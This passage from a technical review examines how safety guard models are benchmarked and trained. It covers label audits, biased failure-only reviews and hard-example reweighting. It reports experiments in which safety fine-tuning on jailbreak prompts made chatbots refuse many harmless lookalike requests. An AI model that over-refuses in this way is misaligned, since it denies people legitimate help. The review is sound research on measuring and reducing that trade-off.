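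The developers gave the verdict "mislabel" to 77% of the cases where the guard had missed something labelled harmful in a benchmark, but to only 3% of its false alarms. These percentages imply that the developers reviewed about 930 missed harms and 490 false alarms. With equal numbers of each, the overall share of mislabels would have been 40%, so the headline figure of 51.5% depends partly on which mistakes this guard tends to make.

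The developers explain this by saying that benchmark annotators are cautious and label borderline content harmful. Their examples include "Write a plan for world domination", "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Most people would probably agree that the first is harmless.

The jokes are less clear, and the two audits might well correct the same label in opposite directions. The developers also count a request for a stand-up routine about women as safe. The students in AIMS worked from WildGuard's definitions. One label there for a request for a comedy sketch about refugees was "uncertain harmful", and a request for an insult about someone's hairy back was labelled "completely harmful".

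HaloGuard's judges applied a different policy from the benchmark's annotators, so some of the 731 labels they judged wrong may have been correct under the annotators' policy. For example, HaloGuard is meant to detect only requests for harmful help, and its developers say it should give a bare insult a score near zero. ToxicChat's researchers were looking for toxicity, so they could reasonably label the same insult toxic. HaloGuard also gets its lowest benchmark score on ToxicChat.

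*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern: harmful answers that annotators had labelled safe. It describes a system in which one language model argues that a chatbot's answer is unsafe, another defends it, and a third gives the verdict. The models have to base their arguments on passages from written policies. The team found the mislabelled answers by looking at cases where the system disagreed with benchmark labels.

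In one example, a chatbot recommended cinnamon and raw egg as a treatment for diabetes. The team changed the label to unsafe because the policy forbids presenting misleading information as fact. In another, a user asked for a fake news article that would cause panic, and the chatbot replied that it was happy to help. The team also labelled this unsafe, under a rule against encouraging or endorsing crime. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common such labels are.

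The correct label for the second case also depends on the policy. In the published excerpt, the chatbot has agreed to help but has not yet written any fake news. The answer is unsafe under a rule against encouragement, but an annotator looking for harmful content could fairly call it safe.

An experiment by Suleymanov and colleagues suggests that the number of labels an audit reports as wrong depends partly on the policy it uses. With rules from MLCommons, an industry group, their system's verdicts matched 84.0% of the labels in a benchmark called JailJudge. With OpenAI's usage policies added and the same underlying language model, they matched 88.7%.

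### Judges who can see the guard's answer

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model that explains its verdicts. Three annotators with master's degrees and experience of language models relabelled a sample of the guard's answers that benchmark labels counted as errors. They could see the guard's verdict and explanation as they worked. They agreed 93.8% of the time, and a majority vote settled the rest. On the corrected labels, the guard's F1 for prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92.

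The explanations may have persuaded the annotators. Someone who reads a fluent argument for "unsafe" before thinking about the prompt is more likely to choose "unsafe". GuardReasoner was also trained on many arguments of this kind. Its developers gave GPT-4o the recorded labels and had it write reasoning that led to them, then trained the guard to imitate that reasoning, including for any labels that were wrong.

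This worry remains despite the 93.8% agreement, because all three annotators read the same argument. Zuo and colleagues found that language models could justify nearly every possible label in the VariErr task, so a good argument for one label is weak evidence against the other. A better test would give some annotators no explanation and others an equally fluent explanation for the opposite verdict. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison. They accept that agreement with the guard's reasoning is a "crude proxy" for how well the guard explains its verdicts.

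A guard's developer could also follow VariErr's example by showing arguments for both verdicts and hiding which one the guard had chosen.

Liu and colleagues also scored other systems on the corrected prompt labels.

| System | F1 on original labels | F1 on corrected labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 | 89.92 | +8.83 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 80.76 | 86.91 | +6.15 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 77.68 | 83.80 | +6.12 |
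| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 78.00 | 81.28 | +3.28 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 68.47 | 69.37 | +0.90 |

A better guard should gain more from better labels, so part of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality. But the annotators reviewed only labels that GuardReasoner had contradicted, so every correction changed a label to match GuardReasoner's answer. On these examples, another system gained only if it had given the same answer as GuardReasoner, and it lost credit if it had agreed with the original label.

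The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, LLaMA Guard 3 originally led the largest GuardReasoner 79.69 to 72.00. After the corrections, it trailed 77.66 to 83.36. We can't tell from this which guard is better, because the annotators never checked the labels that LLaMA Guard contradicted and might have found just as many errors there.

### When nobody checks the guard's successes

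Reviewing only failures can inflate a guard's score even if the judges are careful, independent and unaware of the guard's answer. In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, of which 800 are clear to everyone. On each of the other 200, a randomly chosen rater says "unsafe" with probability 0.6. Three raters label every prompt, and the benchmark records the majority label.

On a contested prompt, a majority of the three raters votes "unsafe" with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. A guard does best by answering "unsafe" on all 200 contested prompts, which matches about 130 of the recorded labels. If it also gets all 800 clear prompts right, its accuracy is 93%. No guard can expect to do better, because the remaining failures depend only on which raters happened to be on each panel.

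The developer sends the 70 or so failures to a new panel of three. The new panel also says "unsafe" 64.8% of the time, so it agrees with the guard on about 46 of them. The developer then announces that 65% of the guard's failures were mislabels and that its real accuracy is 97.5%, even though none of the raters made a mistake and the guard has not changed.

If the developer had sent all 200 contested prompts to the new panel, it would also have reversed about 46 of the 130 labels that the guard had matched. These losses would have cancelled out the gains, leaving accuracy at 93%. A new panel reverses about 46% of all 200 labels, but an audit of failures counts only the reversals that help the guard.

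HaloGuard's corrected scores have this problem. After the developers changed the labels they considered wrong, the smaller guard's F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3, and its rate of missed harms fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers call these figures a "conservative lower bound" because they still counted controversial and unreviewed cases as failures. However, they changed no labels where the guard and the benchmark agreed. If benchmarks often mislabel harmless prompts as harmful, HaloGuard has presumably flagged some of those prompts too. These would be false alarms under its own constitution, but the corrected scores count them as successes. The true F1 could therefore be lower than the developers' lower bound.

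AIMS avoids this bias because the students relabelled prompts across the whole range of uncertain scores, whatever the original label was. But these prompts are unusually hard, so the result can't be applied to a whole dataset.

A check by Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, used a fairer sample. Two language models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled 150 items without seeing the existing labels. The sample had 25 items from each of six benchmarks, including BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and the first Aegis dataset, and was balanced between harmful and harmless content. The models' kappas with the benchmark labels were 0.89 and 0.87. With balanced classes, that means they disagreed with about 5.5% and 6.5% of the labels.

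That is only eight to ten items, so the rates are imprecise. Language models may also miss the same errors as the models that helped to label some of these benchmarks. Still, a low overall rate is compatible with HaloGuard's result. If 5.5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and a guard disagrees with 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones, then 51% of its apparent failures will be labelling errors. Labelling errors can therefore account for half of a guard's apparent failures even when far less than half of the dataset is mislabelled.

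### Why so few cases count as contested

The next table puts the audits side by side.

| Audit | Examples reviewed | What the judges saw | Possible verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues | Prompts with uncertain scores | The prompt and definitions of harm | Four-point scale, or removal | 27.5% of labels changed |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | The guard's failures | Undisclosed, apart from the developers' policy | Mislabel, genuine error or controversial | 51.5% mislabels, 2.9% controversial |
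| Liu and colleagues | A sample of the guard's failures | The guard's verdict and explanation | One final label | F1 for prompts up by 8.8 points |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | Conflicts between the system and benchmarks | The system's verdict and the written policy | One final label | Selected examples only |
| Hu | A balanced sample | The content and a policy, without labels | Flag or do not flag | About 6% disagreement |

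HaloGuard's developers found only 2.9% of cases controversial, while two AIMS students would give different labels to about 22% of prompts. These numbers measure different things, because "controversial" covers only cases that HaloGuard's constitution leaves open. The constitution has 46 policy files and 2,940 subcategories, so it can determine a label for almost any case, including those on which careful people would still disagree. The 2.9% is therefore best read as the share of examples that one very detailed policy leaves underspecified.

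An audit with one reviewer per prompt can't detect disagreement, so a contested prompt gets the reviewer's opinion as its label. GuardReasoner had three annotators, but a majority vote reduced any remaining disagreement to a single label. None of the audits in the table had a second group repeat the work, so they can't show how many of the corrections were stable.

The choice of examples raises the AIMS figure, because prompts with scores near 0.5 should include many that people disagree about. Other parts of the procedure lower it. The students could remove a prompt for being too ambiguous, so some of the most doubtful cases never reached the comparison. The team also reduced the remaining uncertainty to a binary label, which Ferrao and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest that future training methods preserve degrees of doubt.

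Clearer rules probably also explain some of the difference. Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators apply the MLCommons policy to chatbots' answers to nine kinds of attack, and the kappa was 0.786. With about 40% of the answers unsafe, that implies two annotators would differ on roughly 10%, less than half the rate in AIMS. However, answers are often easier to judge than prompts because the harmful content is either there or not.

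Developers also have an interest in the outcome when they judge their own guard. In HaloGuard's audit, classing an example as a "mislabel" turned the guard's failure into a success, while "controversial" left it as a failure. This matters even if the judgements were honest, because in a doubtful case developers will tend to find their own reading of their policy natural, particularly since they trained the guard to share it.

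A better audit would mix the guard's failures with its successes and give them to at least two outside judges who don't know which are which. The judges would apply the policy behind the original label and cite a rule for each verdict, but they could also answer that the policy does not settle the case. This takes more work than having a colleague look through a list of failures, but a few hundred prompts would be enough to show whether the simpler method had gone badly wrong.

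### Scoring a guard against people's stable opinions

The invented benchmark had a ceiling of 93% because each contested prompt had a single recorded label. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring classifiers on such data by comparing their answers with the opinions of individual annotators, after trying to remove the annotators' careless answers.

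The method assumes that each annotator has a stable opinion of each example, meaning the label they would choose most often if asked many times. A single answer may differ from that opinion because of a slip. The method estimates how often slips happen and uses that rate to infer the stable opinions from the recorded votes. It then scores the classifier on how many of those opinions it matches.

In a simplified version of the correction, suppose that 10% of answers are slips. If a share s of annotators really consider a prompt unsafe, the expected share of "unsafe" votes is 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). When 60% of the votes are "unsafe", s is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, so almost all of the disagreement remains and the prompt is contested. When 90% of the votes are "unsafe", s is 100%, so the prompt has a clear label and all the dissenting votes are treated as slips.

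On the first prompt, a guard scores 62.5% for answering "unsafe" and 37.5% for answering "safe", whatever the majority of a small panel said. The best possible score is below 100%, but a developer can see that the shortfall comes from disagreement and that further training can't remove it.

Gordon and colleagues found that ordinary scoring can greatly overstate how well a classifier performs. For a classifier of toxic comments, they measured ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.95 against the usual labels and 0.73 against the annotators' stable opinions.

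This kind of score is most useful when a classifier is meant to reflect what people think. It is less suitable for a guard that enforces a written policy, because an annotator can consistently disagree with the policy. Like VariErr's second round, the method can't detect a mistake that an annotator makes every time. Most safety datasets have no repeat answers from the same person, which makes the rate of slips hard to estimate. A developer could measure that rate by asking some annotators to label a few hundred prompts again.

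### False alarms, misses and human review

HaloGuard's audit would have changed its rate of missed harms a lot but its number of false alarms very little, so it helps to report the two separately. Safety-Flag does so for seven benchmarks. Hu reduced every benchmark to the question of whether to flag the content, and drew about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful.

Hu kept each benchmark's own labels and did not impose a common policy. One of the seven benchmarks, ToxiGen, has toxicity ratings from 1 to 5, and Hu left out items rated 3, so some of the most doubtful cases are missing, as they are from WildGuardMix's test set.

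The models failed in very different ways. Of two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. If about 6% of the labels are disputed, labelling errors can't explain gaps this large. The wording of the question can explain some of them. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false flags and misses reversed in four of 12 tests.

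The four dedicated guards in the study raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which flagged 33% of harmless items on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses may be correct under that policy, even though the benchmark labels them correctly under its own. Giving such examples extra weight in training would teach the guard a new policy, which its developer may not want.

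Hu also tested whether the models' confidence could show which items need human review. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a single number chosen on separate data, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It did not change any verdicts, and it can't help find the model's mistakes because it leaves the items in the same order of confidence.

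Sending people the half of the items that a model was least confident about helped, though more for some models than others. The error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Many of OLMo-2-7B's mistakes were therefore among its more confident answers.

These figures cover only the items that the model still decides. They don't measure how well people would judge the other half, and the students' disagreements in AIMS are some reason not to assume that people would judge it well.

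## Training experiments that give hard examples more weight

In theory, giving hard examples more weight helps a guard model learn the difficult ones, but it also reinforces wrong labels and can flip verdicts on contested prompts. Real training data contain all three kinds of example, so only experiments can show the net effect. Several recent teams look for hard examples by having a trained guard model classify each training example several times, with some randomness in its answers, and counting how many answers match the recorded label. They disagree about which counts mean that an example should get more weight.

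### GuardReasoner: more weight for more wrong answers

Liu and colleagues first trained GuardReasoner, the guard that explains its verdicts, on about 127,000 examples with written reasoning. They then had it answer each example several times and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining example, they picked one right and one wrong answer at random and trained the guard to prefer the right one. This method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

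Three more models, each trained on part of the data, supplied further mixed examples. The final sets had about 15,000 pairs of answers for the guard with 8 billion parameters (8B), 14,000 for the 3B guard and 23,000 for the 1B guard.

Each pair also has a weight:

weight = 1 + Norm(wrong answers − right answers, γ)

Norm scales the difference to between −γ and γ, and Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.2. Suppose the guard answers eight times and the scaling is linear. The largest difference for a mixed example is then 7 − 1 = 6, so an example with seven wrong answers and one right one has a weight of 1 + 0.2 × 6/6 = 1.2. With three wrong and five right, the difference is −2 and the weight is 1 − 0.2 × 2/6, or about 0.93.

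The heaviest pair counts only 1.5 times as much as the lightest, while this stage leaves out examples without mixed answers entirely. The choice of examples therefore probably matters much more than the weights. That choice also treats both labels alike, because whether the guard's answers are mixed doesn't depend on which label the annotator recorded.

The weights depend on the label, and even mild weights can matter for contested prompts. For example, 60 of 100 similar prompts might be labelled "unsafe" and 40 "safe". If a guard nearly always answers "unsafe", the prompts labelled "unsafe" will get weights near 0.8 and those labelled "safe" will get weights near 1.2. Each group then has a total weight of about 48, so the training signal no longer favours the majority label.

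The rule drops a mislabelled example if all eight of the guard's answers contradict the label, but gives it the highest possible weight if only seven do.

The table shows F1 before and after this second stage. The "refusals" column shows how well the guard recognises when a chatbot has refused a request.

| Guard | Prompts | Answers | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, first stage only | 78.57 | 78.46 | 85.99 | 81.01 |
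| 1B, with hard examples | 77.18 | 79.78 | 88.97 | 81.98 |
| 3B, first stage only | 80.00 | 79.30 | 86.51 | 81.94 |
| 3B, with hard examples | 80.80 | 80.75 | 86.28 | 82.61 |
| 8B, first stage only | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |
| 8B, with hard examples | 81.09 | 80.97 | 90.06 | 84.04 |

The average rose at every model size, but by less than one point. The 1B guard lost 1.39 points on prompts and gained 1.32 on answers, so its average improved only because it got better at recognising refusals, which isn't a judgement about safety.

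The comparison doesn't show what caused the gains, because Liu and colleagues report no guard trained on the same pairs with equal weights and none trained for longer on ordinary examples. Label errors in the benchmarks make such small gains even harder to interpret. The annotators' label corrections raised the 8B guard's F1 on prompts about twelve times as much as the hard examples did.

### NVIDIA: right two or three times out of four

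Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), a team at NVIDIA, tried a more cautious rule in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They had a trained guard classify each WildGuardMix training example four times, and it was right every time on 85% of them. They called an example difficult if the guard was right two or three times. They then added copies of the difficult examples to the original training set and trained the guard for a second round.

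The rule is meant to separate difficult examples from wrong labels. If the guard contradicts a label in at least three of its four answers, the label may be wrong, so the example gets no extra copy. The next table shows how often the rule would select an example, assuming the four answers are independent.

| Chance that a single answer matches the label | Chance of two or three matches in four |
|---|---|
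| 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 98% | 8% |

The rule works well against wrong labels that the guard confidently rejects, but poorly against those it has partly learned. If the guard gives the wrong label half the time, the rule selects the example 62.5% of the time.

The rule filters out difficult examples just as strictly. A guard that almost never recognises a certain kind of disguised attack will match the correct label about 2% of the time, so the rule will hardly ever select these attacks, even though the guard has the most to learn from them.

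The rule often selects contested prompts. Suppose again that 60 of 100 similar prompts have the label "unsafe", and that the guard answers "unsafe" 60% of the time on all of them. The rule selects about 41 of the "unsafe" prompts and 20 of the "safe" ones. Adding a copy of each moves the target from 0.60 to about 0.63, a small shift towards the majority label, whereas GuardReasoner's weights favour the minority label. But the 100 prompts now make up 161 training examples, although the guard had already matched the vote share and had little left to learn from them.

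After the second round, average F1 on safety benchmarks was 0.848, compared with 0.841 for the guard trained once. (The paper's text gives the gain as 0.5%.) Most of the improvement was on answers, where F1 rose from 0.836 to 0.846. On two benchmarks with unfamiliar safety policies, average F1 fell from 0.878 to 0.875.

The experiment had no control trained for a second round without the extra copies, so the additional training may explain the gain. Other results in the paper suggest that a gain of this size is not unusual. A guard that learned to answer both with and without written reasoning scored 0.847 when it answered directly, and it had no extra hard examples. The scores of guards trained on four random sets of 5,000 examples had a standard deviation of 0.005, so the difference between two such guards would have a standard deviation of about 0.007, as large as the whole gain. Guards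 trained on the full dataset probably vary less.

Sreedhar and colleagues also used the difficult examples for reinforcement learning, in which the guard generates several answers and is rewarded for the correct ones. In the best of these runs, F1 rose by 1% on one set of answers and fell by 1% to 2% on every other task, which lowered the overall score by 1.1%. They noticed that guards trained this way generally caught fewer harmful cases.

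Repeating an example also repeats its written reasoning. The team's teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, was given the recorded labels before it wrote explanations for them, as GPT-4o was for GuardReasoner. If a label is wrong, each extra copy trains the guard model again on reasoning that supports the wrong verdict.

### Examples the guard never gets right

Both teams leave out the examples on which every answer contradicts the label. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives them more weight instead. Its guard model answers each example three times, and the examples it gets wrong every time appear more often in the next round of supervised training, with written reasoning that leads to the recorded label. Examples it gets wrong only some of the time become preference pairs, much as in GuardReasoner.

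| Answers that match the label | GuardReasoner | NVIDIA | DT-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left out of the second stage | No extra copy | Repeated with written reasoning |
| Fewer than half | Preference pair, above-average weight | No extra copy | Preference pair |
| Half or more, but not all | Preference pair, average weight or less | Repeated | Preference pair |
| All | Left out of the second stage | No extra copy | Left out |

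Applying DT-Guard's rule to raw data would be reckless, because wrong labels are most common among the examples whose labels a good guard model always contradicts. Its developers therefore checked the labels first. A language model relabelled 1.9 million examples, and human experts reviewed cases in which it repeatedly contradicted the original label. If the model's repeated answers were inconsistent, the example got the label "Borderline".

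After this check, an example that the guard always gets wrong is more likely to be difficult. But the check can miss wrong labels, because the developers kept any label that the language model agreed with on its first try. A disguised attack that fooled both the original annotator and the model would keep the label "safe". If the guard then recognised the attack, DT-Guard's rule would give the example more weight, training the guard to miss such attacks.

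*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses another safeguard when training small models to judge whether a robot's plan could cause physical harm, such as by leaving napkins beside a lit stove. When a small model favours the opposite of the recorded label, a larger model writes a new verdict and explanation for the small model to learn from. The larger model doesn't see the recorded label, so it can't simply write a justification for a wrong one.

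### Training on hard examples alone

Giving hard examples more weight carries risks besides wrong labels. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guard that the security company Sangfor updates whenever a new threat gets past it. For each threat, language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. The developers choose each label before a model writes the text, and another model then checks that the text fits the label, so few labels should be wrong.

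Ming and colleagues trained the next version of the deployed guard on different mixtures of hard and easy examples for two threats, requests for help with gambling and harmful requests disguised as role-play. The deployed guard classifies each new example eight times, and an example counts as hard if the guard is wrong at least once or its average confidence is 80% or less.

The deployed guard caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests and blocked 67% of harmless role-play. In the table, "better side" means the label the guard handled better, which was "harmless" for gambling and "harmful" for role-play.

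| Threat and new training examples | Number | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, all | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3 |
| Gambling, hard only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1 |
| Gambling, hard plus easy, more from the worse side | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0 |
| Gambling, hard plus easy, more from the better side | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 |
| Role-play, all | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 98.5 |
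| Role-play, hard only | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.4 |
| Role-play, hard plus easy, more from the worse side | 2,368 | 95.3% | 1.4% | 97.3 |
| Role-play, hard plus easy, more from the better side | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.4 |

Training on hard examples alone gave an F1 score seven to nine points lower than training on everything. Ming and colleagues attribute this to the balance of labels. The original guard missed so many gambling requests that most of its hard examples there were harmful, and a new guard trained on them blocked four times as many harmless requests. In role-play, most of the hard examples were harmless, and the new guard missed more attacks. In both cases, the new guard had the opposite bias to the original, even though the labels were correct. Fithian and Hastie's correction for mined samples addresses this kind of shift.

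Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the guards trained only on hard examples did worse on both kinds of error. They also had about half as much new data, so the two mixtures of hard and easy examples give a fairer comparison. For both threats, the mixture that favoured the side the old guard handled better produced the higher F1, despite having fewer examples.

The best mixtures did only about as well as training on all 4,000 examples, scoring 1.3 points higher for gambling and about the same for role-play. Here mining mainly reduced the amount of training data needed and did little for accuracy, even though the labels were about as favourable to it as a developer could hope for.

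Sangfor's system sometimes adds a round of reinforcement learning that gives the most weight to examples the guard still gets wrong. Unlike NVIDIA's attempt, this helped, raising F1 on the new threat from 92.7 to 96.7 in one update and from 93.5 to 98.4 in another. The results might differ because Sangfor's guard trained on all the accumulated data, including easy examples, and its data for new threats had labels fixed in advance. Even so, in the second update F1 fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on a type of attack the guard had not yet trained on.

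### The hardest half against a random half

The most direct test of choosing hard examples for training used chatbots, which have to refuse harmful requests themselves. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had each chatbot answer 5,000 harmful prompts, written as jailbreaks, 64 times each. Three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful. A prompt counted as harder if it produced harmful answers more often.

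About half of the prompts never worked as jailbreaks, and a few always did. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 2,388 prompts for an 8B chatbot and 2,488 for a 3B one. They trained one copy of each chatbot on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. Each copy learned from one of the chatbot's own safe answers to each prompt, so the two copies differed only in which prompts they saw.

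They ran the comparison twice, once with and once without an equal number of hard negatives, which are prompts that use the role-play and elaborate framing of a jailbreak but ask for something harmless.

The last column of the table is a rough calculation of how well each chatbot separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It assumes that the chatbot gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses above some threshold, and that the scores of harmful prompts and of lookalikes follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

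d′ = z(share of attacks that fail) − z(share of lookalikes refused),

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves d′ the same.

| Chatbot and training | Attacks that succeed | Lookalikes refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 2.0 |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.0 |
| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 1.1 |
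| 8B, hardest half with lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.7 |
| 8B, random half with lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.9 |
| 3B, before training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 1.9 |
| 3B, hardest half with lookalikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 1.4 |
| 3B, random half with lookalikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 1.4 |

With lookalikes in the mix, training on the hardest half of the prompts cut successful attacks on the 8B chatbot from 7.9% to 5.1%, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless lookalikes from 30% to 49%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that choosing the hardest prompts moves the trade-off towards safety and is not better overall.

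The d′ values support this reading. The 3B chatbot separated the two kinds of prompt equally well after training on either half, so the difference between the halves looks like a shifted threshold. The 8B chatbot separated them slightly worse after training on the hardest half. None of the trained chatbots did better than the original. The calculation is crude, since an attack can fail without a refusal and real scores may not follow bell curves. Still, the lower rate of successful attacks is no evidence that the chatbots became better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

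If training on hard prompts only makes a guard model stricter, a developer could get the same result much more quickly without training, by lowering the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, for example.

The lookalikes made a much bigger difference than the choice of hard prompts. Adding them cut the 8B chatbot's refusals of harmless prompts by 35 points when it was trained on the hardest half and by 49 points when it was trained on the random half. Successful attacks rose by only three to five points. Without lookalikes, the chatbots learned to refuse almost anything that resembled a jailbreak, and refusals of ordinary prompts rose from about 5% to between 32% and 55%.

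These results come from one training run per condition, on two chatbots from the same family. The hardness scores also depend on the three guards that judged the answers. If the guards wrongly flag safe answers on some topic, prompts about that topic will look hard.

### When a mined negative is really a positive

Researchers who build search systems have mined hard negatives for years and have measured how many of the labels are wrong. A search model learns from questions, each with a relevant passage and some irrelevant ones. Developers find hard negatives by taking the passages that the current model ranks highest but nobody has marked as relevant. But annotators read only a few passages per question, so an unmarked passage may well be relevant.

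Qu and colleagues at Baidu examined such passages by hand in MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions, when they developed RocketQA, a system from 2021. About 70% of the top-ranked passages not marked as relevant were in fact relevant or close to it. Training on the mined passages as hard negatives without filtering them lowered the model's ranking score from 33.3 to 26.0. When a second, more accurate model first removed the passages that were probably relevant, the score rose to 36.4 instead.

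The same problem appears in the datasets that developers use to train search models today. In 2025, Thakur and colleagues at the University of Waterloo had language models look for relevant passages among the mined negatives. Relabelling those passages as relevant improved search models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR, a standard group of benchmarks.

A rate of 70% is probably far too high for most guard data, in which a person or a model has at least assigned a label to each example. The comparison is closest where "safe" only means that nobody marked the example as harmful. In ToxicChat, any harmful prompt with a low enough automatic score is labelled "safe", so a guard that flags it will seem to have raised a false alarm. A developer who treats ordinary user traffic as safe runs the same risk. In both cases, mining false alarms will collect harmful prompts that the guard correctly flagged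 and train it to ignore them.

### Hard negatives built in pairs

Developers can avoid this risk by writing hard negatives instead of mining them. They choose the label before writing the text, so the label is less uncertain than a mined example's. But the difficulty of a written example, unlike that of a mined one, hasn't been measured, so it may turn out to be easy for the guard to classify.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes the most systematic version. For each kind of harmful request in the policy, the developers had language models write a harmless request on the same topic, using as many of the same words as possible. A request for help with arson and a fire investigator's question might both mention accelerants and ignition points. Each harmless request has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic. Since the topic and many of the words match, a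 guard has to use the purpose of the request to tell the two apart.

The data include about 156,000 harmless twins. The developers keep each pair in the same part of the data, so the guard is never tested on the twin of an example it trained on. They also apply disguises, such as role-play or an academic pretext, to both the harmful and the harmless requests. Otherwise the guard could learn that a mention of research makes a request safe, and attackers would soon exploit that.

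An early failure shows why both harmful and harmless examples matter. When the developers first added other languages, they translated only the harmful examples. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm, and it confidently flagged a Chinese sentence meaning "the weather is nice today". Translating the harmless examples as well reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

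A label fixed in advance can still be wrong if the language model doesn't write what the developer asked for, or if a twin meant to be harmless contains usable instructions. HaloGuard's developers use automatic checks to catch both errors. The label also reflects their own policy, so the pairs can't show which label is right in a contested case. If a policy counts every joke about a group of people as safe, the guard will learn that rule from the pairs, even if careful raters disagree with it.

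HaloGuard's main results include no version trained without the pairs, so it is unclear how much the pairs contribute to its scores. The closest test among safety classifiers uses images. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes edited copies of unsafe images that change only the unsafe feature. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of several small image models, with and without the safe copies. The copies improved results on new images when training data were scarce, but they also made the training sets larger, so pairing may not explain all of the improvement.

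The chatbot experiment by Gupta and colleagues is the best evidence that harmless lookalikes reduce over-refusal, although its lookalikes were not matched to particular harmful prompts. Sangfor's system combines the two approaches. Its developers generate harmful and harmless examples on the same topic, check the labels, and only then use the guard's mistakes to choose which examples to keep.

### Comparisons that would settle more

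None of these guard studies changes the weights while keeping the training examples the same. Doing so for GuardReasoner would take one more run per guard size, with γ set to 0 so that every pair has a weight of 1. NVIDIA's experiment would need a second round in which the extra copies are a random sample of the same size. Both teams would also have to repeat the training several times, because the gains they report are small enough to be due to chance.

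The studies also don't break down results by how much human raters agreed, although some benchmarks would allow it. For example, the kappa of 0.55 for prompts in the WildGuardMix test set implies that the three raters split two to one on roughly a third of the 1,756 prompts, or nearly 600. If a guard's accuracy on this test rose by 0.7 percentage points, about the size of the gains above, it would classify only about 12 more prompts correctly. If all three raters agreed on those 12, the guard would have learned to recognise difficult cases, but if the raters split on them, it might only have become better at predicting the majority vote of a panel of three.

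## Training experiments that filter or repair suspect labels

A developer can remove the examples a guard gets wrong, or change their labels, instead of training harder on them. Nobody can recheck a large dataset by hand, so the developer first needs an automatic way to find the labels most likely to be wrong. The common methods all use a trained model for this, but its predictions can differ from a label even when the annotator made no mistake.

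### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, proposed mapping every training example by its "confidence" and "variability". After each pass through the data, the developer records the probability that the model gives to the example's label in the dataset. Confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation.

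Most examples have high confidence and low variability, which makes them "easy to learn". An example with low confidence and low variability is "hard to learn", because the model's predictions disagree with its label throughout training. An example with high variability is "ambiguous", which means only that the model's predictions for it keep changing.

To see where wrong labels end up on the map, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which a model must choose which of two people or things fits a blank. After retraining, the flipped examples had much lower confidence, and a simple classifier could separate them perfectly from the others using confidence alone. But the researchers had flipped only easy examples, and annotators are more likely to make mistakes on difficult ones.

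They then ran this classifier on the original labels. It flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of the 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Two of the researchers relabelled samples without seeing the original labels and found that 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples were "mislabeled or ambiguous", compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged examples. So low confidence is a useful warning sign, but these figures don't separate errors from cases that have no clear answer.

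Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared the SNLI map with annotators' votes and found that people often disagreed on examples with low confidence. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement. Disputed examples therefore tend to lie in the same part of the map as wrong labels. This fits the VariErr results, in which most of the 100 lowest-confidence labels were valid.

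### One prompt on the map

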